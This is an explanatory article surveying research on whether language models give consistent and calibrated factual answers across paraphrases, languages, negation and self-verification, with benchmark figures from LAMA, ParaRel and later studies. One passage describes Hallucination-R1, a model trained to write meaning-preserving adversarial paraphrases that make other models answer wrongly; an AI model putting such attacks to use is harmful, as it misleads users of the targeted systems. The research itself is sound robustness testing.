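# Consistency and calibration of knowledge extracted from pretrained language models

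## What it means to read facts out of a language model

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. Given the words "Dante was born in", it returns a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next, and a good model gives much of the probability to "Florence". The model learned this association in training, and whatever it retained is stored in its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. People ask such models factual questions every day, so it matters how far the answers can be trusted. Two tests can be done without looking inside the model. The first checks whether the answers to related questions agree with each other, and the second checks whether the confidence attached to the answers matches how often they are right.

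### How predicting text leaves facts in the weights

Most current chatbots run on autoregressive models, which predict each token from the ones before it. Such a model computes the probability of a passage as a product:

p(w₁ … w_N) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(w_N | w₁ … w_N₋₁)

Training changes the weights so that the model assigns real passages a higher probability. Much of the gain comes from learning grammar and style. But when the next word in a passage is someone's birthplace, grammar only limits the options to place names, and the remaining error shrinks only if the weights link that person to that city.

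*How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) tracked how a small model learned facts from invented biographies. Each invented person had a unique name and six attributes, such as a birthplace and an employer. The researchers tested the model on sentence patterns it had never seen for that person, so it could not answer by repeating memorized sentences. Learning went through three phases. The model first learned which attribute values were common overall. Its performance then plateaued at the best level possible without knowing anything about individuals, and the plateau lasted longer when there were more people. Finally, the model learned which attributes belonged to each person.

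During the stall, the model was developing the mechanism it uses to recall facts. Zucchet and colleagues adopt an earlier account of this mechanism, in which early attention layers combine the parts of a name into one representation, feed-forward layers use that representation to look up stored information about the person, and a late attention layer selects the attribute the sentence requires. When they gave a new model the attention patterns of a fully trained one, the stall disappeared. They also found that as soon as the model had learned facts about individuals, it began to make overconfident predictions about people who were not in its training data.

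Some facts appear far more often than others in real text, and language models learn the frequent ones more reliably. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) reports that small models got about 15–19% of facts right when the fact occurred fewer than 1,024 times in the training text, and 77–84% when it occurred more often. However, between one checkpoint and the next, the models in *LMEnt* (2025) lost some facts that had just appeared more than a thousand times in training, and learned some that had appeared ten times or fewer.

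A model may also store a fact but fail to produce it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) calls a fact encoded if the model can complete it inside its original paragraph, and known if the model can answer four differently posed questions about it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95–98% of the tested facts but failed to recall 25–33% when they had to answer without intermediate reasoning. A wrong answer from a leading model is therefore weak evidence that the fact is missing.

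### Base, post-trained, autoregressive and masked models

A model that has had only this training is a base model. It continues documents, so when given a question, its most likely continuation may not be an answer. A post-trained model is a base model that developers have trained further with examples, human preferences or rewards, and every public chat model is one. The difference affects measurement. Calderon and colleagues had to add a question format to their completion test because post-trained models tend to answer questions rather than continue a text.

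Masked models, of which Google's BERT (2018) is the best known, learn instead to fill in hidden tokens using the text on both sides. Much of the early research on factual knowledge used them, and its results do not necessarily hold for autoregressive models. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik, 2026) tested both kinds on the same facts and compared the probability each model gave its chosen answers with how often those answers were right. The average gap ranged from 0.400 to 0.585 for the eight masked models and from 0.077 to 0.395 for the autoregressive ones. The masked models were small, but size does not explain the whole difference, since an autoregressive model with 125 million parameters had a gap of about 0.30, while a BERT model of similar size had a gap of 0.45.

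### From knowledge bases to closed-book questions

A knowledge base is a database of facts in a fixed form, usually triples of subject, relation and object such as (Dante, born-in, Florence). Building one from text requires a chain of specialised programs and often human annotators. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) suggested querying a pretrained model instead. Querying a model requires no schema or annotation, and users can ask about any relation that a sentence can express.

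The LAMA (LAnguage Model Analysis) test measures how much factual knowledge a pretrained language model holds. It uses one template per relation, such as "[S] was born in [O]". Each test item fills in the subject and hides the object, and the model ranks about 21,000 candidate words for the gap. The subject-relation-object triples came from Wikipedia, the public database Wikidata and a collection of common-sense statements. LAMA also includes 305 questions from a reading test, reworded as sentences with a gap.

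The larger BERT model ranked the right word first for 32.3% of the Wikidata facts and for 10.5% of a set of facts about places and dates of birth and death. On one-to-one relations, such as a country and its capital, it reached 74.5%. A conventional extraction system scored 33.8% on the Wikidata facts, but it had received sentences stating the facts and generous help in matching names. BERT's result was striking for a model that nobody had trained to answer questions. However, a baseline that always gave the most frequent object for each relation scored 22.0%, so a good part of BERT's 32.3% might require no knowledge of the subject.

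Petroni and colleagues called their scores a lower bound, because a different template might draw out a fact that theirs missed. Kassner's dissertation, *Consistency and Completeness of Knowledge Acquired by Language Models*, gives the example of "Paris is the capital of", which can just as well be completed with "fashion". The scores can also be too high. *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (2021), a review of this literature, collects evidence that BERT can guess answers from surface cues in the sentence, and that adding a negation or an irrelevant statement sharply reduces its accuracy. The scores are therefore a lower bound on what the model can be prompted to output, but less clearly a lower bound on what we would want to call knowledge.

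The next step was to ask ordinary questions instead of using fill-in-the-blank sentences. In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020) introduced the term closed-book question answering, by analogy with an exam taken without notes. They trained a model called T5 to answer questions without consulting any documents. On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, its test score rose from 29.1% at 220 million parameters to 50.1% at 11 billion, and to 60.5% after extra training on filling in hidden names and dates. They also warned that the training objective does not guarantee that a model will learn any particular fact, and this still applies.

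A language model also differs from a database in how it handles missing and conflicting facts. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2024) point out in *How Reliable are LLMs as Knowledge Bases?* that a conventional knowledge base returns either a precise answer or nothing, and that algorithms find and resolve conflicts among its entries. A language model can always produce a next token, and no such algorithm has resolved the conflicts in its weights.

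### Five readouts

A readout is the procedure that turns a model's output or internal state into an answer or a probability. Mahaut, Aina and colleagues (2024), in *Factual Confidence of LLMs*, sort the ways of getting a confidence into five families:

- Token probability is the probability the model assigns to the words of an answer.
- Repeated sampling puts the same question many times, with some randomness in the output, and takes the agreement among the answers as the confidence.
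- Stated confidence is what the model writes when asked how sure it is, as a number or in hedging words, which *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) treats as two separate signals.
- The model's verdict on a proposed answer is the probability it gives to "True" when the prompt shows an answer and asks whether it is correct; Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, call this P(True).
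- A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the model's internal states to predict whether a statement is true or an answer will be right.

Mahaut and colleagues found that probes were the most reliable method across eight open models, but a probe requires access to the model's weights and labelled examples. Probes may also measure something different from the other methods. Work surveyed in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) indicates that a model's internal states can contain signals of truth that are absent from its written answer.

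Even one readout can give very different numbers for the same answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) measured the token probability of each answer while changing only the text before it. The average was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer, which asked for a best guess and a probability. A statement such as "the model is 70% confident" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the readout and the prompt.

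### Five properties that can come apart

Accuracy is the share of questions that a model answers correctly, but the measured share depends on how answers are graded. Roberts and colleagues reviewed 150 answers that automatic scoring had marked wrong and found that only 62% were actually wrong. Most of the rest were correct answers in different wording, correct answers missing from the key, or replies to questions that nobody could answer without more context.

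Paraphrase consistency is the share of pairs of equivalent questions to which the model gives the same answer. If it completes "Seinfeld originally aired on" with NBC and "Seinfeld premiered on" with ABC, that pair counts as inconsistent. The example comes from *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021), which introduced ParaRel, a collection of such paraphrases. The paper scored consistency separately from correctness because a model can be consistent but wrong. Its simplest baseline, which gave the most common object for a relation whatever the subject, was 100% consistent and 23.1% accurate. Zheng and colleagues also want wrong answers to be inconsistent, presumably because a stable error is harder to spot. They found that larger models were more consistent even when wrong.

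Logical consistency is agreement among answers to questions linked by negation, implication or another logical relation. Kassner measures it by collecting rules, such as "if X is a dog, X has a tail", and counting how often a model accepts the condition but rejects the conclusion. Negation is simpler to test. *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* (2019) inserted negations into LAMA and found that early models completed both "Birds can" and "Birds cannot" with "fly". A model could reword its answers without error and still be logically inconsistent.

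Coherence is the equivalent of logical consistency for probabilities. A set of stated probabilities is coherent if they could all come from one probability distribution, which requires, among other things, that the probabilities of a statement and its negation sum to 1. A model with coherent probabilities can still give logically inconsistent answers. Suppose a model assigns probability 0.4 to a composer having been born in Florence, 0.3 to Rome and 0.3 to Naples, and answers "yes" only when the probability is above 0.5. It will answer "no" for each city, but "yes" when asked whether the composer was born in one of the three.

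A model is well calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Calibration is a property of a set of answers and cannot be checked on a single one. High accuracy does not guarantee good calibration. Across the many tasks in the BIG-Bench test suite, Kadavath and colleagues saw no noticeable correlation between their models' accuracy and calibration on a task.

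Calibration and coherence are the easiest pair to confuse, but a model can be calibrated without being coherent. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 statements, half are true. When asked whether each statement is true, a model always gives a probability of 0.5. When asked whether each is false, it gives 0.8 for 500 statements, 400 of which are false, and 0.2 for the other 500, 100 of which are false. Both sets of answers are calibrated, but the two probabilities for each statement don't add up to 1.

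| Statements | Probability of "true" | Probability of "false" | Sum | Number actually false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 400 |
| 500 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 100 |

The answers to each form of the question are perfectly calibrated. Half of the statements given a 0.5 chance of being true are true, and 80% of those given a 0.8 chance of being false are false. Yet for every statement the two answers sum to 1.3 or 0.7 instead of the required 1, an inconsistency that a researcher who tested only one form would miss.

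The two forms also differ in usefulness. Kissling and colleagues note that a constant 50% can have a calibration error of zero while giving the user no information. Here, the answers separate likely from unlikely statements under one wording but not the other. Averaging the two answers would make the probabilities coherent but no longer calibrated. In the top row, the average of 0.5 and the 0.2 implied by the other form is 0.35, but only 20% of those statements are true.

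It is easier to construct a model that is coherent but badly overconfident, such as one that gives each of the 1,000 statements a 0.9 chance of being true and a 0.1 chance of being false.

Elazar and colleagues observed that nothing in the training of these models explicitly targets consistency, which leaves open how many of their failures are permanent. Some may arise in any model that learns to predict text. Others may come from post-training, or from a poorly chosen prompt or readout. A failure that one kind of training produces may also be removable by another kind.

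## Whether the answer survives a change of wording or language

Most research on paraphrase consistency builds on ParaRel, which Elazar and colleagues published in 2021. Later studies reuse its measure, correct it or extend it to other languages.

### How ParaRel measures agreement

ParaRel starts from LAMA's single sentence pattern for each relation. Elazar and colleagues added correct paraphrases from an earlier automatic collection, searched Wikipedia for more, and wrote some themselves. This gave them 328 patterns for 38 relations, with 2 to 20 for each. The patterns for birthplace include "[X] was born in [Y]", "[X] is native to [Y]" and "[X] is a [Y]-born person". With Adriaan Pauw as the subject, BERT-large filled these three with Amsterdam (correct), Madagascar and Luxembourg.

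As in LAMA, the model has to predict the hidden object. An unrestricted model may predict a word that fits the sentence but isn't an answer, such as "tv" for the network that first aired a show. The test therefore has the model rank only the objects that occur in the data for that relation. This makes the task easier, so consistency would probably be lower without the restriction.

The consistency score is then the share of answer pairs that match, averaged over facts and then over relations. A relation with n patterns has n(n−1)/2 pairs for each fact. If the model answers A, A, A, B, B to five patterns, three A pairs and one B pair match out of ten, so consistency is 0.4. That is lower than the 60% share of the most common answer, and it would be the same if A and B were both wrong. If only one of the five answers differed, consistency would be 0.6.

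Elazar and colleagues also report the model's accuracy on LAMA's original wording and the share of facts it gets right on every pattern.

Pairwise agreement makes sense only for relations with a single correct answer. Greece borders both Albania and Bulgaria, so a model that answers "Albania" to one paraphrase and "Bulgaria" to another is not inconsistent. Elazar and colleagues excluded seven relations with multiple correct answers from the consistency score, leaving 31. Faulty paraphrases could also produce false disagreements. Graduate students checked a sample of 156 paraphrases and accepted 95.5%. If 4.5% of all paraphrases were faulty, about 9% of pairs would contain one, far fewer than the 39% of pairs on which the best model gave different answers.

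### What the 2021 models did

BERT-large got 48.1% of facts right in the original wording, gave the same answer in 61.1% of pairs of wordings, and was right on every wording for only 29.5% of facts. Its consistency was 92% for facts about capitals but 44% for facts about who owns something.

BERT-large gave the right answer to at least one pattern for 65.7% of facts. It was more consistent on these facts (65.2%) than on those it never got right (48.1%), but about a third of pattern pairs still produced different answers for the facts it got right at least once. The model may have got some of these facts right by chance, since it had several attempts and a short list of candidates.

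The baseline that always gives a relation's most common object is perfectly consistent because it ignores the subject, so consistency means little unless accuracy is reported with it. Counting only the facts that are right on every pattern helps, but the baseline still scores 23.1%, the same as its accuracy, while the language model RoBERTa-base scores 16.4%.

Elazar and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared models trained on different amounts of text. A small RoBERTa trained on one million tokens had a consistency of 37.1%. Larger versions trained on 10 million and 100 million tokens were more accurate, but their consistency was lower, at 29.8% and 31.5%. Consistency exceeded that of the smallest model only with a billion tokens, when it reached 50.6%.

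In *UniArk*, Yang, He and colleagues (2024) attributed the strong effect of wording to how often each phrase occurs in the training text. If "was born in" is much more common than "is native to", training mostly improves predictions after the common phrase. They also argued that ParaRel was too small and too uniform, and used GPT-3.5 to write a larger collection, ParaTrex, with 1,526 paraphrases for 40 relations. Elazar and colleagues had already trained BERT to give matching answers across paraphrases, which helped somewhat, and later work on repairs builds on that idea.

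### Scale, retrieval and instruction training

Hagström, Saynova and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency*, cleaned up ParaRel and ran it on newer models. Each query is supposed to have one right answer, but the original data had duplicates, such as listing both Sony and Nintendo as the maker of the SNES-CD. They removed these duplicates and the official language relation, leaving 30 relations. They tested LLaMA, a family of autoregressive models from Meta, and Atlas, a smaller model that looks up Wikipedia passages before it answers.

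| Model | Right in original wording | Consistency | Right in every wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 48% | 60% | 29% |
| LLaMA, 7 billion parameters | 67% | 67% | 36% |
| LLaMA, 65 billion parameters | 75% | 71% | 43% |
| Atlas, 330 million parameters | 80% | 74% | 42% |
| The same Atlas without retrieval | 41% | 60% | 24% |

Making LLaMA about nine times larger raised its consistency by only four points. Retrieval helped more than size did, since Atlas, which retrieves text from Wikipedia, was slightly more consistent than the largest LLaMA. Atlas lost that advantage when it had to answer without retrieval, though it had not been adapted to work that way. Even with retrieval, it gave different answers to the two prompts in about a quarter of paraphrase pairs.

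Some of those disagreements come from the test itself. For example, the candidates for birthplace include both Glasgow and Scotland. Elazar and colleagues had said that a city and its country don't contradict each other, but the test counts them as a disagreement because it requires identical answers. Hagström and colleagues found overlapping candidates in 12 of the 30 relations. Some patterns also produced awkward English, such as "died at Edinburgh". Both problems affected every model's measured consistency, and overlapping candidates affected some models more than others, so small differences between models on this test are hard to interpret.

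Instruction training seems to have made little difference to consistency, at least in the models of 2024. Zheng and colleagues compared base and post-trained versions among 26 models and found no notable difference, though they tested whether a model keeps its answer when shown alternatives, not when the question is reworded. They took the model's own answer to a question, generated similar wrong answers, and built 20 multiple-choice versions of the question, each offering the original answer, three of the alternatives and "unsure". The score is the share of versions in which the model picks its original answer again. Models that were more consistent when right also tended to be more consistent when wrong, with a correlation of 0.78 across the models.

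Zheng and colleagues also illustrate how a small change of wording can change an answer. They prompted an older OpenAI model, davinci-002, with "Michael Jackson passed away at the age of", and it assigned 52% probability to 50. When they rephrased this as a question, 50 was again the top answer, with 76%. For the much less famous Frantisek Janouch, the top answer to the first wording was 91, with 5.3%, and the next four ages each had between 4.2% and 4.4%. The question form put 82 first with 3.0%, barely ahead of 84. When the leading answers are almost tied, a slight shift in the probabilities is enough to change which one comes first. This would explain why answers are least consistent for facts a model hasn't learned, but it is less useful for explaining disagreements on well-known facts.

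### Results from 2026

In ParaRel, models fill in blanks from a list of candidates. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) instead asked 13 post-trained models open questions. GPT-4.1-mini wrote several paraphrases of each question, and two automatic checks removed paraphrases that changed its meaning. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, human annotators agreed with the checks 96.9% of the time.

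GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, answered 38.3% of the SimpleQA questions correctly in their original wording and averaged 37.4% over all wordings, but it was right on every wording for only 25.0% of questions. The two averages are close because gains and losses from rewording cancel. Faghih and colleagues took the most common result across the wordings of each question and found that GPT-4.1 lost 11.3% of the questions it had originally answered correctly and gained 7.2% of those it had not. The losses and gains were almost equal as shares of all questions, at about 4.3% and 4.4%, because the model had originally missed more questions than it got right.

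Measuring the share of questions a model answers correctly in every wording sets a standard that gets stricter with each added paraphrase. A model with an independent 95% chance of being right on each wording would get all nine wordings of a question right only 63% of the time. Scores on this measure are therefore not comparable between tests with different numbers of paraphrases, whereas expected pairwise agreement doesn't fall just because there are more wordings.

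Faghih and colleagues also graded each answer only as correct, incorrect or not attempted, so a model that names a different wrong person each time is always marked "incorrect" and looks stable. This may be why GPT-4.1-mini appeared more stable than GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA. Its grade on the original wording differed from its most common grade on 6.9% of questions, compared with 13.9% for GPT-4.1, but about 80% of its answers were wrong. Other models switched between answering and declining. GPT-4o, for example, declined 55.8% of the original questions and 63.6% of the paraphrases.

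Larger models and models that reason before answering were more stable on average across four factual and mathematical tests. With reasoning, the largest Qwen 3 model answered 69.8% of questions correctly in every wording on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, up from 44.1% without reasoning. On SimpleQA, however, four of the six Qwen 3 sizes became less stable with reasoning. These models got at most 5% of SimpleQA right, and reasoning presumably can't make an answer more stable when the model doesn't know the fact.

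In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to find worst-case paraphrases, rewarding it when a paraphrase kept a question's meaning but led another model to a wrong answer. Its instructions suggested devices such as double negatives, nested clauses and archaic language. They tested it on questions that each model had answered correctly in their original wording. On factual questions from SimpleQuestions, GPT-5 failed 9.9% when given one paraphrase of each, and failed 26.0% at least once when given five. Qwen2.5-3B, the model that the paraphraser was trained against, failed 40.1% and 86.7%.

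The paraphraser was trained to cause errors, so these error rates are not what ordinary rewording would produce. Some of its paraphrases also changed the question. A failure counted only if an automatic judge accepted the paraphrase. On another test set, this judge accepted 87% of first attempts, while human annotators accepted 83% on a smaller sample. Still, changes of meaning are unlikely to explain most of GPT-5's failures.

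### Disagreement without any rewording

A model can also give different answers to the same prompt. Chatbots usually choose each token at random according to its probability, and a setting called temperature controls how often they choose less likely tokens. If a model gives one answer with probability 0.7 and another with probability 0.3, two replies to the same prompt will match with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. A researcher who rephrased the question between the two replies might attribute the 42% disagreement rate to the wording, even though random sampling alone would produce it.

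Both 2026 studies dealt with this by turning off random sampling, so that the model always takes the most likely token. That removes most of the noise but not necessarily all of it. Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025) note in *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance* that hardware rounding errors, among other causes, can change a modern model's probabilities between two runs of the same prompt.

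Turning sampling off can also distort the answer. Piratla and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash when Kreeda Bharti, an Indian organisation, was established, which was in 1992. At the default temperature the replies varied but averaged 1991.7, while at temperature zero the model consistently gave the wrong year, 1986. A better control is to ask the question many times in each wording and check whether answers differ more between wordings than between repeats of the same wording. Agreement across paraphrases can also serve as a confidence score, one of several that *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) compares.

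### Agreement across languages

Fierro and Søgaard (2022), in *Factual Consistency of Multilingual Pretrained Language Models*, extended ParaRel to 46 languages by machine translation. They first measured consistency within each language, comparing Greek patterns only with other Greek patterns, for example. The multilingual masked models mBERT and XLM-R both averaged 0.43 over all the languages. In English, mBERT reached 0.53, the same as the English-only BERT.

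Translation can also produce faulty paraphrases. Native speakers reviewed half of the patterns in 11 languages and rejected 16% on average. Correcting them changed the results by only one or two points in a couple of languages, so bad translations don't explain the low scores. Removing the full stop at the end of each sentence had a larger effect, raising mBERT's consistency in Chinese from 0.46 to 0.51.

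mBERT was almost as consistent in Japanese (0.52) as in English, but its accuracy was 0.15 in Japanese, compared with 0.35 in English. Part of its consistency in Japanese came from repeating the same frequent wrong word, a weakness it shares with the most-common-answer baseline.

To compare answers between languages, a program must recognise that a Greek answer and a Korean one name the same thing. *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency*, a study of 12 open models in 17 languages, uses a dataset with every subject and object translated for this purpose. Simple agreement counts it as a success when a model is wrong in the same way in two languages, so *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) takes only the claims that a model judges correctly in English and counts how many it still judges correctly in translation. This score should be reported alongside accuracy, because a model that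 answered "true" to every claim would score 100%. It would judge only the true claims correctly in English, and it would judge all of those correctly again in translation.

Recent models' answers still vary with the language of the question. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) asked 30 models the same questions in six languages. Larger models were more accurate, but several with more than 20 billion parameters still did noticeably better in some languages than in others. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) sampled 20 answers per fact from each of four open models, translated them into English and compared how often each answer came up. It describes the models' factual behaviour across languages as "systematically unstable". Some of the measured difference must be noise, because two sets of 20 random answers will rarely match exactly even when drawn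 from the same distribution.

Two different faults could cause these gaps. A model may favour a different answer in each language, as if it kept separate stores of facts. Or it may favour the same answer in both but with less confidence in one, and so give more varied replies in that language. Suppose a model gives the right year 80% of the time in Hindi and 40% of the time in Hebrew, with its other Hebrew replies spread thinly over many years. Single replies in the two languages will agree only about a third of the time, but the most common reply will be the same in both. Taking the most common of many replies would then remove the disagreement. If the favoured answers differed, taking the most common reply would instead make the disagreement more consistent.

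Piratla and colleagues used this difference to tell the two faults apart in five models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. One test used questions from Wikipedia pages that exist in only one language, and the other mixed languages within multiple-choice questions. They drew ten replies to each version of a question and combined them. The gap between languages shrank steadily as they added replies, and they estimate that about 90% of cases in the first test and 95% in the second fit the scattered-replies explanation. The first figure depends on a numerical measure of similarity in meaning, which could miss the difference between two similar names. The second avoids this problem because it compares choices among four fixed options.

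If the estimates are right, most of the disagreement between languages in these models comes from differences in confidence, and the favoured answer is usually the same in each language. But replies in Hebrew are scattered, so someone who asks only once may not get the favoured answer.

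## Negation, implication and checking one's own answer

Unlike a paraphrase, a negated question should get the opposite answer. A model that answers "yes" to "Is Florence in Italy?" should answer "no" to "Is it false that Florence is in Italy?" If it answers "yes" to both, a researcher can tell that one answer is wrong without knowing which. A model that contradicts itself on 20% of such pairs gets at least 10% of its individual answers wrong. Logical tests are therefore useful even without an answer key, provided that the questions are clear and the model doesn't just tend to answer "yes".

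### Negated sentences and questions

In *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, Kassner and Schütze compared each model's top prediction for the missing word in LAMA's sentences with and without a negation. The two predictions should differ, because a word that correctly completes "Platonism is named after" can't also correctly complete "Platonism is not named after". BERT-large's top prediction was Plato for both, with a higher probability in the negated sentence. On relations in which many subjects share an object, the top prediction stayed the same for 45% of facts with BERT-large, and for 79% and 89% with two versions of ELMo, an earlier model.

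Kassner and Schütze also compared how the models ranked all the candidate words for a sentence with and without "not". Any two sentences about birthplaces might produce similar rankings, so as a control they compared pairs such as "Einstein born in" and "Newton born in". In all but two groups of facts, changing the person altered the ranking more than adding "not" did.

Completions are weak evidence of what a base model would accept as true, because the model learns what people write. People write "birds cannot fly" about penguins, for example, and they rarely write where someone was not born. Kassner and Schütze suspected that the rarity of negated sentences in training text was part of the problem. They trained a BERT model from scratch on an artificial corpus with equal numbers of positive and negative sentences, such as "x is good" and "x is not bad". It correctly completed about 90%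 of the sentences it had seen, but only 20% of new ones that followed from the same patterns. After further training to label sentences as true or false, it labelled every unseen sentence correctly. BERT could therefore learn negation from labelled sentences, but balanced text alone was not enough.

Models from 2026 still have trouble with negated questions. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) added "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" to questions from six existing tests, two of them about images. A model asked "What is not the capital of Spain?" can name any city except Madrid. But on questions they had answered correctly without the negation, the eight models repeated their original answer in 37–71% of cases. GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 52% and Claude Sonnet 5 in 40%. On PopQA, one of the two sets of purely factual questions, the figures were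 45% and 34%.

When the models did change their answer, the new one was nearly always of the right kind, such as another city. They repeated an answer more often when they had been more confident in it, which is surprising because a model that is more confident that Madrid is the capital of Spain should be better able to exclude Madrid. Yoon and colleagues examined the internal states of four open models and found that negation weakens the components that retrieve the original answer and strengthens others that favour a stock alternative, such as Paris. If the original answer has strong support, the weakening may not be enough to change the answer. Models were also especially likely to repeat an answer that was already the stock alternative, such as Paris in a question about France.

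In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found two mechanisms in two open models. One suppresses the negated idea, and the other, which was more prominent, builds a representation of the whole negative phrase. The models answered wrongly when attention in the late layers promoted simple shortcuts, and disabling those attention components greatly improved accuracy. In these models at least, the failure occurs after some components have processed the negation correctly.

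The repetition rates of GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 probably overstate how often these models would contradict themselves in ordinary use. Yoon and colleagues checked that their questions were grammatical and unambiguous, but people rarely need to ask questions like "What is not the capital of Spain?" A chatbot trained to be helpful might treat the "not" as a typo and answer the question the user probably meant. Yes/no questions largely avoid this problem.

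### Stacked negatives and models that reason

Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, wrote 350 yes/no questions and four variants of each. In one question, the model is told that the ground is wet if it is raining and that it is raining now, and must say whether the ground is wet. The contrapositive variant replaces the rule with the logically equivalent "If the ground is not wet, then it is not raining". A second variant asks whether it is "NOT the case that the ground is NOT wet", and a third asks "Is the ground not wet?", which reverses the expected answer. The fourth changes only the grammar, usually to the passive voice, as a control for ordinary rewording.

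| Model | Original right | All five right | Contrapositive | Double negative | Passive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9% | 60.3% | 72.4% | 84.6% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, reasoning | 96.0% | 85.4% | 94.5% | 92.3% | 98.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9% | 86.6% | 93.8% | 93.1% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning | 92.9% | 86.6% | 93.4% | 95.4% | 99.0% |
| o4-mini, a reasoning model | 98.6% | 96.9% | 98.6% | 98.0% | 99.7% |

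The last three columns give the share of questions that the model answered correctly in both the original and the changed version. GPT-5.4-mini rarely failed on the passive version, so rewording alone can't explain its errors on the contrapositive. Turning on its reasoning mode removed most of the gap. Telling it to think step by step had almost no effect: the share of questions answered correctly in all five versions rose only from 60.3% to 61.7%.

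Reasoning did not improve GPT-5.4's overall score, because a large gain on one type of question was cancelled by a large loss on another. The share of nested-negation questions it got right in every version rose from 50% to 94%. The share for questions about "all" and "some" fell from 92% to 20%, because with reasoning the model answered "Cannot be determined" to 119 of 250 questions that did have an answer. Without that category, reasoning raised its overall score from 85.7% to 97.7%.

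Answering "yes" to one version of a question and "cannot be determined" to another is a failure, but a milder one than answering "yes" and "no". *Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical Question Answering* (2026) states that negating a statement should swap the answers "true" and "false" and leave "unknown" unchanged. It also separates cases in which the premises leave the matter open from cases in which they settle it but the model still answers "unknown". GPT-5.4's new errors are of the second kind. Gu and Chen call their strict score consistency, but it requires every answer to be right, so a model that got all five versions wrong would also fail. That can't have happened often, since even with reasoning GPT-5.4 got the original question wrong only 7.1% of the time.

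### Implication and compound statements

Checking consistency under negation takes two answers, but some other relations take more. *Consistency in Language Models* (Novikova, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) reviews several kinds of consistency, including transitivity, which requires that if X implies Y and Y implies Z, then X implies Z. *Developing Trustworthy Language Models with Consistent Predictions* (Jang, 2024) tests models for several of these kinds across different tasks. No model was consistent in every test, and larger versions were not always more consistent than smaller ones.

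For rules such as "if X is a dog, X has a tail", researchers often take the rules whose premise a model accepts and report the share whose conclusion it rejects, called the violation rate. If a model accepts the premises of three rules and rejects one of the conclusions, the rate is 1/3. BeliefBank and ConCoRD, two systems that repair contradictions, also look for conflicts among a model's separate answers.

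*A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models* (2019) calls this the conditional rate and contrasts it with the global rate, the share of all examples that violate a rule. If the three rules above belong to a set of ten, with one rule per example, the global rate is 1/10. A model can lower its global rate by rejecting more premises, because a rule with a rejected premise can't be broken. The conditional rate avoids this problem but is unreliable when the model accepts few premises, as in the example above, where the rate of 1/3 is based on only three rules.

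Asking about the premise and the conclusion separately also avoids a dispute over the word "if". In an example from *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026), a model accepts the inference from "the Eiffel Tower is not in London" to "if the Eiffel Tower is in London, Socrates was born in Greece". Formal logic allows this because it treats any "if" statement with a false premise as true. Most people would object that the tower has nothing to do with Socrates, and the benchmark marks the answer as inconsistent with everyday reasoning. Asking models to judge whole "if" sentences would mix such differences with real contradictions.

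*Logical Consistency of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (Ghosh, Hasan and colleagues, 2024) also checks consistency on compound statements, which it builds by combining facts from knowledge graphs (databases of linked facts) using "and", "or" and negation. A model is consistent on "A and B" if it accepts the combination exactly when it accepts both A and B on their own. It should accept "A or B" when it accepts at least one of them. The models, which included GPT-4o, usually received relevant facts from the graph along with the question, as a fact-checking tool might supply them.

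Ghosh and colleagues found that the models lacked logical consistency, especially on the more complex queries. In one test without the supporting facts, the consistency score was 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. Answering by coin toss would score about 0.5, so a score that low suggests a systematic tendency in the answers rather than noise.

Their negated statements replace the object with a different one instead of adding "not". For example, "Dante was born in Florence" would become "Dante was born in Rome". This avoids models' difficulties with "not" but changes what counts as a contradiction. A model that accepts both birthplaces contradicts itself, but one that rejects both is only mistaken, because a person could have been born in neither city.

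### When a model rejects its own answer

In September 2023, ChatGPT answered "what is 7+8?" with 15, but when asked whether 7+8=15 was true or false, it replied "False". Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) used this example in *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs* to introduce a test of whether models judge their own answers to be correct. They call the request for an answer the generator query and the request to judge it the validator query.

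If a test only asks a model whether its own answer is correct and counts how often it says yes, a model that approves everything will score 100%. To avoid this in arithmetic, Li and colleagues asked for a correct and an incorrect answer and had the model judge them, so that "True" was the consistent verdict only half the time. For closed-book questions, the model wrote one correct and one misleading answer, such as Walter and John for Bruce Willis's real first name. It was then given both in random order as a multiple-choice question and had to pick the correct one. Random choices would score 50% in either design.

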